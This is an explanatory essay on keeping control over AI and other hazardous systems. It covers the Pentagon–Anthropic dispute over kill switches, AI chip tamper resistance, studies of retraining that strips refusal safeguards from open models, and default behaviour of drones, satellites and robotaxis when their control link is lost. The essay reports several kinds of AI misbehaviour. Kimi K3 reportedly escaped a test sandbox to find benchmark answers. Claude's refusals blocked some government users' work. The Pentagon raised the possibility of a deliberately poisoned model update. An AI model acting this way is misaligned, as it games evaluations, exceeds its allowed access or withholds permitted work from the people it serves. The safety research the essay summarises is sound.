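The renewal scheme is safer than a remote switch, but a chip that wrongly stops may have been doing something people depended on. Bombs do not have this problem in peacetime, when a PAL that wrongly stays shut harms nobody. Before installing the lock on a chip, somebody has to establish that its users can cope if the chip stops, and for a general-purpose chip nobody knows who all the users are.

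### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 a dispute over who could switch off a military AI system reached the American courts. Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, a model from Anthropic, since 2024. From March 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, used a special version called Claude Gov. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Department wanted a contract that allowed all lawful uses.

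*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, recounts the dispute based on largely undisputed facts. On 24 February Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, which would bar it from defence work, or invoke a law that could compel it to supply Claude on the grounds that Claude was essential. Anthropic refused. President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using its products, and on 3 March Hegseth signed the designation.

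The written justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating the contract. He warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". Two weeks later he told the court that Anthropic's leaders were "reasonably likely" to do so.

Anthropic answered that it couldn't. Axios' *Anthropic* describes a filing in which the company told a federal appeals court that once the Pentagon has deployed a model, Anthropic has no visibility into it, no technical control over it and no kill switch. The evidence in the California case was more detailed:

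- Anthropic supplies the model to the Department or its contractor and afterwards cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down.
- A deployed model does not change by itself, and Anthropic has to train a complete replacement to update it.
- Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot block anything.
- The ban on certain uses was only a contract term, which Anthropic had no technical means to enforce.

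The government offered nothing to rebut this. A week after warning about a shutdown, Michael filed a second declaration that left the warning out. The government's lawyers later wrote that real-time access was not the Department's "true concern". They now said Anthropic might deliver a new version it had deliberately poisoned.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic. The law Hegseth had used concerns adversaries who might sabotage a system, and Lin found no reason to think that a company which openly argued about contract terms would secretly sabotage one. Many defence suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to. Lin also cited an email that Michael sent Anthropic the day after the designation, saying the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

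Hegseth had made a parallel designation under a 2018 law. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review that designation, and on 25 September the court upheld it two to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a blog's account of the opinion, the majority read the law as covering anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motives. On the missing kill switch, the majority said that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour in every new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber".

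Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that, according to the opinion, restrictions Anthropic had trained into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority held that balancing the risks was a job for the president and the secretary of war. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, read the law as aimed at deceptive acts and warned that the next supplier would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

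The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggest because they apply different laws and neither found that Anthropic had a remote switch. The evidence consistently suggests that it did not. The appeals court's argument about new versions is better than the Pentagon's original one. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, had raised it at the hearing in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* reports that he told the lawyers to forget the kill switch and consider that the model is unpredictable and that the AI of three months from now will be totally different.

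But that argument applies to every company that trains models, including whichever one replaces Anthropic. The buyer can test each version before using it, as the Department and its cloud providers already did with Claude. Tests can miss something that a model's maker has carefully hidden, so the buyer still has to trust the maker to some extent. The Department relied on the same mixture of testing and trust with its other AI suppliers.

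An earlier incident shows a more ordinary way for a vendor's choices to stop a user, without anyone deliberately locking the system. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the commercial version of Claude, which refused some of the agency's requests because its training made it cautious with the general public. The refusals continued until Anthropic and its partners arranged suitable access.

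Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as open in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because in three major cases since 2018 the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive.

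### Vendor, operator or state

With a permissive action link (PAL), the laboratories build the lock, a military unit holds the weapon, and the code comes from higher up, on the president's authority. The people who could misuse the weapon do not have the code, which is held by others far away.

Most AI systems lack this separation. When a customer uses a model over the internet, the vendor holds both the weights and the power to close the account. On the Pentagon's classified systems, the operator has the model and nobody outside has a key. A licensed chip would come closest to the PAL, because the operator would hold the machine while a government, or someone it appoints, issued the licences.

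The argument for letting the vendor hold the key is that it knows its own system. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Department that the company based its limits on its understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that it was not second-guessing military expertise. This is a good reason to listen to a vendor, but a weaker reason to give it a veto. Michael testified that in December 2025 Anthropic's leaders said the Department would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the two bans. If so, a company would have held the closest thing in the dispute to a PAL code. Amodei said publicly that military decisions belong to the Department, not to private companies.

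In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration's position, argues that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty for the military by reserving a say over lawful uses, even where nobody suspects sabotage. Commanders made the same complaint about PALs. Buyers usually respond to such a supplier by buying from somebody else. Anthropic accepts in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that the Department may do so, but objects to the security label, which goes well beyond a lost contract.

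Leaving the key with the operator best ensures that the system will work when needed, but it gives the least protection against the operator. A unit that finds its lock inconvenient can set the code to all zeros, as Blair said Strategic Air Command did, and a company in a hurry can similarly widen an agent's permissions.

A government has a better claim to the key than a company does, since voters can remove it and courts can review its actions. The nuclear arrangement, however, placed the president's authority above the units that held the weapons. In the Anthropic dispute, the Department was the user, the negotiator and the judge of the risk, and Michael wrote the risk assessment while he was negotiating the contract. The Department's own rules called for an assessment by its under secretary for intelligence. Foreign buyers of a chip that needed Washington's licence would also share Pakistan's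 worry.

Splitting the key between two people is an old safeguard, used in four-digit locks where each person knew half the code. It works well for a bomb, because neither person can open the lock alone and the bomb does no harm while it stays locked. If a chip licence needed two signatures, say from a government and an independent body, neither could authorise a forbidden use alone, but either could stop the chip by refusing to sign.

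## Tamper resistance in other hands

A lock on a device delays a thief, which helps if someone recovers the device in time. A foreign government that captures a device can spend years studying it in a laboratory. The owner then depends on tamper resistance, which is the device's ability to withstand, reveal or respond to interference by whoever holds it.

### Evidence, resistance and response

A seal that breaks visibly leaves evidence of tampering, and a hard coating resists tampering for a while. A device can also respond to tampering by erasing its secret keys when somebody opens the case. Evidence helps only if the owner can come back and inspect the device, whereas an automatic response works even if the owner never sees the device again.

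The American government's standard for cryptographic modules, FIPS 140-3, builds these protections into a four-level scale. A cryptographic module is a component that stores secret keys and uses them to encrypt or sign data. atsec (2019), a testing company, summarises the physical requirements:

1. Ordinary production-grade components.
2. An opaque cover and evidence of tampering, for which *A Survey on Trust Metrics for Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2021) gives the example of a seal or coating that visibly breaks.
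3. A strong enclosure or coating that prevents direct probing, with covers and doors that detect tampering and trigger a response.
4. A detecting and responding envelope around the module, plus protection against abnormal temperatures and voltages and against deliberately induced faults.

*Anti-Tamper Radio* (2021) explains that, from the third level up, a module responds to tampering by erasing its critical secrets. The previous version of the standard, quoted in *SpaceTEE* (2017), required a fourth-level module to detect and respond to "all unauthorized attempts at physical access".

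Few products reach that level. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) counts four, from IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken any of the four, although somebody broke an older IBM device. Their makers publish little about how the protection works, so outsiders can't judge it well. Petrie and Aarne think a state could probably defeat the best current enclosures, but they can't estimate the cost per device.

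Public American documents describe the protection of nuclear weapons only in outline. The Defense Department's *Nuclear Matters Handbook* describes limits on wrong code entries and two other features that only some weapons have. One lets a person disable essential components without an explosion, and the other automatically damages critical components if it senses an attempt to reach them.

### A submarine and a drone

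In March 1968 the Soviet submarine K-129 sank in the North Pacific with 98 men and three nuclear-armed missiles. The Soviet Navy searched for weeks and gave up. The US Navy found the wreck more than three miles down, with the help of recordings from underwater listening stations.

In the summer of 1974, a CIA ship posing as a deep-sea mining vessel gripped a sunken Soviet submarine with a giant claw and began to lift it. Part of the claw broke on the way up, and most of the submarine fell back to the seabed. The CIA recovered part of the forward section, including the bodies of six sailors, whom the crew buried at sea. The agency has never published a full list of what else it found. Soviet ships watched from nearby and did not intervene. Moscow would have learned nothing from seals on the missiles, because the Soviet Navy had not found the wreck and so could not inspect it.

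In December 2011 the United States lost an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealth reconnaissance drone, over Iran. Iranian television soon showed it largely intact. Iran said its forces had taken control of the drone electronically, while American officials blamed a malfunction. President Obama asked Iran to return the drone, and Iran refused. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that American officials had considered a covert mission to recover or destroy the drone but decided not to risk a wider conflict.

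Because the United States had lost the drone, its engineers could not examine it to find out why it had come down. The two governments' accounts still conflict.

In 2014 Iran unveiled what it called a copy of a captured aircraft, though outside experts doubted that it matched the original. Copying such an aircraft takes years of work on materials, engines and software, but someone who captures a set of model weights can run it the same day on suitable hardware.

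### What today's AI chips withstand

Developers can encrypt stored weights, but a chip has to decrypt them to use them. Confidential computing is meant to protect the decrypted weights by running the model in an isolated part of the processor. The chip produces a cryptographic report of the code running there, and the developer can check this report before sending the key that unlocks the weights. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes how this can keep weights and customers' data from a cloud company's own administrators, and how developers could use it to run private models on hardware they don't own.

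Its designers intended it for rented computers, not captured ones. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's version, puts sophisticated physical attacks on the chip outside the threats the system covers. Intel's security notice *TEE.fail* (2025), on research into its server processors, repeats that such attacks are out of scope. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, quotes RAND's finding that the security features of Nvidia's H100, an AI chip (GPU), "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Gekker and colleagues add that even the most advanced systems rely on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any one can expose the weights.

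Ansari sorts the possible holders into three groups:

- Companies that want to avoid fees or reporting rules would mostly tamper with software, and existing techniques can in principle stop them.
- Well-funded groups that are not states could attack some chips physically.
- States have laboratories that can take a chip apart, but each chip needs individual work, so tampering with thousands of them would be impractical even for a state.

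Ansari concludes from this that AI chips don't need to be tamper-proof. It is enough if cheating costs the first two groups more than complying, and if a state that tampers with its own chips leaves traces that inspectors can find. Nuclear inspectors rely on seals and accounts in a similar way.

This argument works for rules about computing power, because a state that wants to train a large model secretly needs thousands of chips, but it doesn't work for stolen weights, because a thief needs to extract them from only one chip. Suppose a thief has 300 protected chips, all holding the same weights, and a 1% chance of extracting the weights from each. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. In practice the thief would also learn from each failure. And unlike a state that has signed a treaty, the thief will not let inspectors check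 the chips for signs of tampering.

To protect model weights, Gekker and colleagues propose a "secure weight module", a sealed device that stores the model and does all its computing inside. It would accept only a few kinds of request and would have no general-purpose software to attack. It would have to run a large model nearly as fast as an ordinary chip, whereas existing sealed modules only do fairly simple cryptography. Any enclosure also needs a path for air or liquid to carry heat out without letting tools in, since a single Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts, as Petrie and Aarne point out.

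In July 2026 Gekker and colleagues thought the full module was probably several years from production. They cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing tamper resistance against states. FIPS 140-3 was not explicitly designed to provide that level of resistance. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) notes that designers must build the deepest protections into the chip before manufacture, so companies can't add them later. Petrie and Aarne estimate that once a manufacturer starts work on built-in protection, protected chips will take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace unprotected ones in leading AI development. For much of that time, a developer that puts its weights on hardware in another country will depend on the holder's honesty or lack of skill.

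Even a perfect enclosure would have to let the model's answers out, and a rival could train an imitation on enough of them. Gekker and colleagues regard this as an unsolved problem for many uses.

### A model that anyone can download

When a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer contain the model. It can't recall or update the copies, and anyone who has one can retrain it at will. Any lasting protection has to be in the weights themselves.

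The usual safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Retraining, even for innocent purposes, can weaken this safeguard, so researchers have proposed dozens of ways to make it last. Many report that their methods withstand thousands of steps of hostile retraining. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that the best methods withstand only several hundred steps when other researchers test them.

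Hossain and colleagues ran the same tests on 21 open models, five of which other researchers had specially hardened. For each of nine kinds of tampering, they ran an automated search with 40 trials to find the most damaging settings. A program scored the models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on how fully and convincingly they complied. The researchers counted only settings that lowered a model's score on a general knowledge and reasoning test by no more than a tenth, since a compliant model is of little use to a criminal if tampering has ruined its abilities.

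Every model ended above 0.74 under the worst tampering. An ordinary version of Meta's Llama 3 reached 0.88. One hardened version reached 0.87, so the hardening gave practically no protection. Another, hardened with a method called TAR, did better at about 0.76, but its score on the general test had fallen from about 45% to 18% before anybody tampered with it. Some of that drop came from not following the answer format, but most came from wrong answers.

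The researchers also tested seven published defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while preserving the model's abilities. They then tuned two of the defences against a much weaker attack. In the best case, the harm score after that attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of the same attack, no tuned defence kept the score below 0.82. Such a defence may therefore stop a careless or half-hearted attempt to tamper with a model, but not a determined one.

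Most of these models were small, with up to 8 billion parameters, or individual weights. Models with 32 and 70 billion parameters were about as easy to change in limited tests. Retraining the largest open models is more expensive because they are far bigger, but the expense only limits who can do it.

### Removing the knowledge

A model trained to refuse still has the dangerous knowledge. Developers can instead try to keep that knowledge out by removing the relevant material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute, tested this with biological threats. The researchers filtered out documents on the subject and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on the missing subject, more than ten times better than existing safeguards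 added after training, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. But they could still use dangerous information supplied with the question, for example through a search tool.

The Chinese company Moonshot tried something similar with hacking. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that it removed material related to cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open model with about 3 trillion parameters, because it did not want to push the limits of what freely available models can do. Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of exploiting real software flaws:

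| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the previous model | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks that K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%. Without them, it would have scored 57 percentage points higher than its predecessor, K3, and the cuts reduced that gain by only 9.5 points. Anyone who downloads K3.1 Pro therefore still gets a model that is far better at hacking than K3.

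One likely reason filtering did less here is that hacking overlaps with ordinary programming. A developer can remove documents about dangerous viruses without making a model worse at most other things, but a model that is good at finding and fixing bugs already has much of the skill needed to exploit them. Moonshot wanted K3.1 Pro to be good at programming, and reports that it came within a point of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on a coding test. Moonshot also built it by training K3 further, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about attacks.

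Because the cuts have a small effect, an attacker would gain little by putting the material back. Judging by the version trained without the cuts, the gain would be about ten points on Moonshot's test. For the same reason, the cuts are a modest safeguard even if retraining does not undo them at all.

Moonshot's Kimi K3 shows why a developer has to get tamper resistance right before release. British and American government testers examined the model in July 2026, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave 27 July as the deadline for publishing the weights. According to TechInformed, the testers found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations. Moonshot released the weights anyway. In August, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test sandbox to look up a benchmark's answers online. Because the weights are public,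 Moonshot can correct only the copies it runs itself.

### When the response is a mistake

Hardware that responds to tampering can also respond when nobody has tampered with it. A nuclear weapon that disables itself by mistake won't work when ordered, which violates the "always" half of the always/never requirement. Petrie and Aarne list a low false-alarm rate among the design goals for their enclosures, and the rate has to be very low if an enclosure permanently disables the chip inside. Suppose an operator has 100,000 protected chips, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of a false alarm in a year, and a thief tampers with one other chip. The enclosures would disable about 101 chips that year, about 100 of which nobody had tampered with.

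False alarms may also happen all at once. Protection at the highest FIPS level includes a defence against abnormal temperatures, and a cooling failure, such as a broken pump, could heat every enclosure in a data centre at the same time. If the enclosures respond by erasing keys, the operator can load new ones and carry on, but if they destroy the chips, the operator loses the whole data centre.

Erasing weights by mistake does much less harm, because the developer has other copies. In this respect AI is easier to protect than a bomb or a drone, which favours a device that erases its contents readily but destroys hardware only as a last resort. However, a machine may also hold the only record of what an agent was doing when something went wrong, so an erasure triggered by a fault can destroy the evidence of that fault.

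A device can avoid this by sending its records out before anything happens. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each chip regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that the owner investigates when the signals stop. Gekker and colleagues suggest signed error reports that reveal nothing about the weights. A fuller report is more useful to investigators but creates another way for the weights to leak.

Sealed hardware hampers investigators even when no alarm goes off. Gekker and colleagues report that companies avoid confidential computing partly because they are unsure how to handle an incident without looking inside the protected area. Repairs are also difficult under the design Petrie and Aarne prefer, in which nobody ever reopens an enclosure. If each chip in a sealed rack of 72 has a 5% chance of failing in a year, the chance that all of them last the year is about 1 in 40. Petrie and Aarne suggest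 including spare chips from the start, which keeps the rack running but leaves failed chips inside, where engineers cannot examine them.

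## What the system does when the control link fails

When a protected chip's "all OK" signals stop, its owner can send somebody to look at it. A drone or submarine that stops hearing from its controllers has to follow a rule that somebody chose beforehand. There are five basic rules:

- Stop. This suits a machine that does no harm at rest, such as a factory robot. An aircraft can't do it, and a car that stops in a junction blocks the junction.
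- Hold, by circling or waiting until the link comes back. Most faults are short, so this wastes little work, but fuel or battery charge limits the wait.
- Return to a known place. The owner gets the machine back if it can still navigate and the way is clear.
- Carry on with the last order. Jamming then achieves nothing, but the order may be out of date and nobody can cancel it.
- Act on sealed instructions that somebody wrote for this situation. They can allow for more than a simple rule can, but the writer had to guess what would have happened.

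Designers often combine several responses to a lost link. A large military drone typically waits a short time, flies a preset route to a holding point, and comes down in a chosen area if its fuel runs low. In American airspace it also transmits a code for a lost link, so that air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft off its route.

The choice is difficult because a broken radio, an enemy's jamming and the death of the controllers can all produce the same silence.

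### Bombers, submarines and Perimeter

From the late 1950s, American bombers followed a procedure that the Air Force first called "fail safe" and later "positive control". On a warning, they could take off and fly towards the Soviet Union, but only as far as a fixed point outside its territory. Each crew turned back there unless it had received a coded order to attack and confirmed it was genuine. If the radio broke or was jammed, or if the take-off was a mistake, the bomber would fly home. The procedure became widely known in April 1958, when the Soviet Union complained about the flights at the United Nations.

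Under positive control, bombers turned back unless they received an order to attack. The rule put preventing an unauthorized attack ahead of making sure an ordered one happened, so an enemy could have turned the bombers back by destroying the headquarters before it sent the order. To reduce that risk, from February 1961 the Air Force kept a general in the air around the clock, in a flying command post that could send the order if the headquarters on the ground was destroyed. Once a crew had received the order, only another message could call the bomber back.

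Britain uses sealed instructions in case an enemy destroys its government before it can order retaliation. It keeps one of its four missile submarines at sea at all times, and each new prime minister writes a letter of last resort by hand to the commander of each submarine. If the commander concludes that the government no longer exists, he opens the letter and follows it. The options are reportedly to retaliate, to hold fire, to join an ally's forces, or to use his own judgment. Officials destroy the letters unopened when a prime minister leaves office, so an enemy can't learn from the old ones what a British submarine would do.

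A submarine commander who loses contact first has to work out why. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting. Such checks take time, and the longer the silence lasts, the less likely it is to be an ordinary fault. Suppose faults cut a submarine off ten times a year, while an attack that destroys the government comes once in a thousand years. When contact is first lost, a fault is 10,000 times more likely than an attack. If only one fault in 10,000 lasts more than four days, the two are about equally likely after four days of silence. This calculation is unreliable if an enemy could be jamming the signal, because the enemy can keep jamming for as long as it chooses.

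The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter in the 1980s, which reportedly treats silence from senior commanders as part of the evidence for an attack. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (Depp and Scharre, 2024) describes how it is supposed to work. Once someone activates Perimeter, a network of sensors looks for signs of a nuclear strike. If the sensors detect one, the system waits a set time for a signal from senior commanders. If none arrives, it bypasses the normal chain of command and gives launch authority to a fairly junior officer on duty. Russian officials called the system "combat ready" in 2011 and said in 2018 that it had been improved.

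Perimeter may make a hasty launch less likely, because a leader who knows that retaliation will follow anyway has less reason to launch on an uncertain warning. But a detected explosion and lost communications may not be independent signs of an attack. One accidental nuclear explosion near a command centre could trigger the sensors and cut communications at the same time, just as a bomb exploding near Thule could have silenced both the radar and the bomber monitoring it.

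The duty officer is then the remaining check. Depp and Scharre recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly reported an apparent American missile attack as a malfunction. Petrov was suspicious because the alert showed so few missiles and the early-warning radars had not detected them. An officer whom Perimeter had just put in charge might have no second source to consult, and the loss of contact with commanders would seem to confirm the alarm.

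American and Soviet systems responded to silence in nearly opposite ways. An American bomber that received no order to attack turned back, whereas a loss of contact would bring Perimeter closer to a launch. The Americans were guarding mainly against an accidental attack, and the Soviets against a first strike on their leaders. The British arrangement is closer to Perimeter in purpose, but it leaves the decision to a prime minister, who makes it in advance, and a commander, who has time to check.

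### Drones that didn't come back

In 2017 a small American Army drone flew more than 600 miles, from southern Arizona to Denver, after its operators lost contact with it. Depp and Scharre cite this flight, and a stealth drone that ended up in Iran after its operators lost contact with it over Afghanistan, as reasons to keep nuclear weapons off any uncrewed aircraft or submarine meant to return. Unlike a nuclear missile, which is launched only after somebody has decided to attack, a drone bomber could lose its link while on patrol.

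On 2 August 2010 a Navy MQ-8B Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. The Navy had programmed it to return to base and land if the link failed, but because of a software fault it flew about 23 miles in the wrong direction, into restricted airspace near Washington. Operators regained control from another ground station about half an hour later and landed it safely. The Navy grounded its Fire Scouts until it had corrected the software.

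The return rule was sensible, but the system didn't carry it out correctly. Lost-link software rarely runs, so faults in it can go unnoticed for a long time. To find them, testers have to cut the link on purpose rather than just check that it works.

Returning to base also depends on accurate navigation. An Iranian engineer claimed in 2011 that Iran had fed the stealth drone false satellite positions so that it landed there instead of at its base. Whether or not that happened, the rule is vulnerable to this method, because an enemy who can jam a control link may also be able to interfere with navigation.

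### The satellite that kept transmitting

On 5 April 2010 the communications satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to commands from its owner, Intelsat. It kept receiving signals from the ground and sending them back down as it drifted out of its assigned position. As it passed other satellites, it could pick up and rebroadcast signals meant for them, so their operators had to move satellites and reroute traffic to avoid interference.

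As a last resort, Galaxy 15 was meant to reset after going long enough without commands from the ground. It would eventually lose its correct orientation, its solar panels would stop charging the battery, and the loss of power would reset its electronics. Engineers expected this in late summer, but it happened on 23 December, more than eight months after the failure. The satellite then accepted commands again, and Intelsat put it into a safe mode and uploaded new software to prevent a repeat.

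The reset was passive in Sandia's sense because nobody had to trigger it, but it was very slow. A timer that switched off the transmitters after a week without a command would have ended the interference in April, but it could also have cut off paying customers during a long fault at the ground station. In August 2022 Intelsat lost control of the same satellite again, and its transmitters kept working at first, as they had before.

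### Robotaxis that stopped, and one that moved

Engineers call a driverless car's safe state a minimal risk condition, which usually means stopped and preferably out of traffic. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Cruise had programmed its cars to stay put after some kinds of collision and to pull over after others. The software misclassified this collision as a side impact, so the car pulled towards the kerb, dragging the woman underneath it for about 20 feet.

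The accident exposed a flaw in the kind of rule a machine follows when nobody is directing it, although the control link played no part. Pulling over is usually safer than stopping in a traffic lane, but here it made the pedestrian's injuries worse. California suspended Cruise's permits, and the company recalled 950 cars to change the software so that they would stay still after such a crash.

Stopping can also cause problems. *Wired* reported that nearly 60 Cruise cars stopped around San Francisco over about 90 minutes in June 2022 after losing contact with a company server. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit about a third of the city and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo, the largest American robotaxi company, had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a remote worker to confirm before crossing. The cars sent so many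 requests at once that a backlog formed, and stationary cars blocked junctions until Waymo suspended the service.

Even when the link works, help can come too late if there aren't enough people at the other end. Suppose 1,000 driverless cars ask for help at once, 50 workers are on duty and each check takes 30 seconds. The last car waits ten minutes. On an ordinary day, with requests spread out, the same 50 workers would rarely keep a car waiting.

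Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals without trouble that day, and that it would give them information about power cuts to reduce their requests for remote confirmation. This shifted the default from waiting towards driving on, which was reasonable for cars that could usually handle dark signals without help.

A vehicle that stops and waits for instructions still uses energy. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) describes how Waymo cars idling in holiday gridlock in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked traffic for hours. The control link had not failed, but a car waiting for a lost link to return could also run out of charge, and then it could not pull over even if told to.

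No single default would have been safe in all of these cases. Moving on was wrong for the Cruise car but right for most of the cars at dark signals. Loss of contact should have switched off Galaxy 15's transmitters, but a drone that switched everything off would crash. Designers have to pick a rule for each machine and situation, and they will not think of every situation. According to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), Waymo's cars were still encountering events in August that they had no script for. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, argues that hidden failure modes like these are found only in real-world testing, and that developers of AI weapons who rely entirely on simulation could miss something catastrophic.

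### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sets American policy on autonomous weapons. It defines them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Its broad definition of failure includes degraded communications, jamming, spoofing and decoys.

The main rule requires a weapon to complete an engagement within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from the operator before continuing. If it has also lost its control link, it can't get that input, so it must stop attacking.

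Under the directive, an autonomous weapon that loses contact may carry on while it is still inside its time and area limits, provided it meets the other requirements. The 2012 version required that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not choose new targets for themselves if communications failed. The 2023 version has no such clause. However, it exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they are not meant to work autonomously in any mode, so a weapon designed to start choosing its own targets when the link dropped would not be exempt.

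The directive calls for developers to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives, not to reach the lowest possible risk. It states that this does not mean never engaging targets. This is the always/never requirement without a numerical threshold for either part. The directive does not apply to unarmed platforms, including unarmed drones that fly off course.

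President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11*, signed on 5 June 2026, gave the defence secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also ordered yearly reviews, giving the policy its first fixed revision cycle, as CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out. No replacement text appears to have been published by early December.

Congress may add its own requirements. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a Senate committee's draft that would require ways to intervene in or terminate an engagement, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, and a central record of failures and near misses. The House version leaves more to the Pentagon. The proposed record, which would be the first of its kind for autonomous weapons, may be more useful in lost-link cases than manual control, which needs a working link.

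### Permission that lapses and returns

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, proposes a finer rule in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. Oktenli treats permission, the set of actions the software may take without asking a person, as a state that changes over time. When the link fails or the sensors degrade, the set should shrink at once. It should grow again only after the evidence has stayed good for a while, or after a second source or an operator has confirmed it.

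The proposal mainly concerns how a weapon regains permission to fire after losing it. If permission returns as soon as one reading improves, an enemy can influence when the weapon may fire by switching a jammer on and off. Even without an enemy, a link that hovers around a threshold will make the weapon repeatedly gain and lose permission. Engineers have long prevented this kind of rapid switching in thermostats by having them turn on at one temperature and off at another, which is called hysteresis.

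Oktenli gives no numbers, arguing that the right ones depend on the weapon and the mission. Suppose a drone scores its link from 0 to 1 every ten seconds. A simple rule lets it act on its own whenever the score is at least 0.70. A rule with separate thresholds withdraws that permission below 0.70 and restores it only after three consecutive readings of at least 0.80.

| Seconds | Link score | Permission with one threshold | Permission with separate thresholds |
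|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | Yes | Yes |
| 10 | 0.65 | No | No |
| 20 | 0.72 | Yes | No |
| 30 | 0.68 | No | No |
| 40 | 0.85 | Yes | No, one good reading |
| 50 | 0.66 | No | No, count starts again |
| 60 | 0.83 | Yes | No, one good reading |
| 70 | 0.86 | Yes | No, two good readings |
| 80 | 0.88 | Yes | Yes |

With one threshold, the permission changes six times in 80 seconds. Separate thresholds reduce that to two changes but increase the time without permission from 30 seconds to 70.

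Requiring several good readings protects very well against luck. Suppose that during jamming each reading has a 10% chance of looking good by accident, independently of the others. If one good reading is enough, permission returns after ten readings on average. If *k* in a row are necessary and each has chance *p*, the average wait is

(1 − *p*ᵏ) / ((1 − *p*) *p*ᵏ)

readings, which for three in a row is 1,110, or about three hours at one every ten seconds. It protects much less against an enemy who knows the rule, since that enemy can simply leave the link alone for 30 seconds. This is why Oktenli wants independent confirmation as well as patience, and wants testers to attack the recovery rule itself.

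One objection is that an enemy who knows that jamming takes away a weapon's permission will jam all the time. Oktenli answers that letting a weapon keep full permission when its evidence is bad doesn't defeat jamming, and that designers should decide in advance what it may still do in a degraded state, such as navigate, track a target or return home. That keeps the weapon useful, but the enemy has still stopped it from firing, which was probably the aim. This could be very dangerous when the system is defending a ship. In the 70 seconds that permission was off in the example, a missile travelling at 300 metres a second would cover 21 kilometres. Oktenli accepts that such a system needs a different recovery rule from a munition loitering near civilians.

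*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) tests similar rules on software agents. It compares a rule that restricts an agent immediately, but restores its authority only after *k* consecutive good observations, with a symmetric rule that acts when a score crosses a fixed level. The symmetric rule always restricted the agent eventually, but it took longer when the decline was more gradual. The paper suggests combining an immediate response to a sharp drop with a fixed level as a fallback, but does not test the combination. The fallback would matter for a control link that degrades too slowly to trigger the immediate response.

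The gap between the thresholds can also be too wide, leaving the system restricted long after the trouble has passed. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026), which uses hysteresis to stop automated agents from endlessly reversing one another's decisions, notes that designers have to calibrate the gap to avoid this without making it so small that the system keeps switching in and out of restriction.

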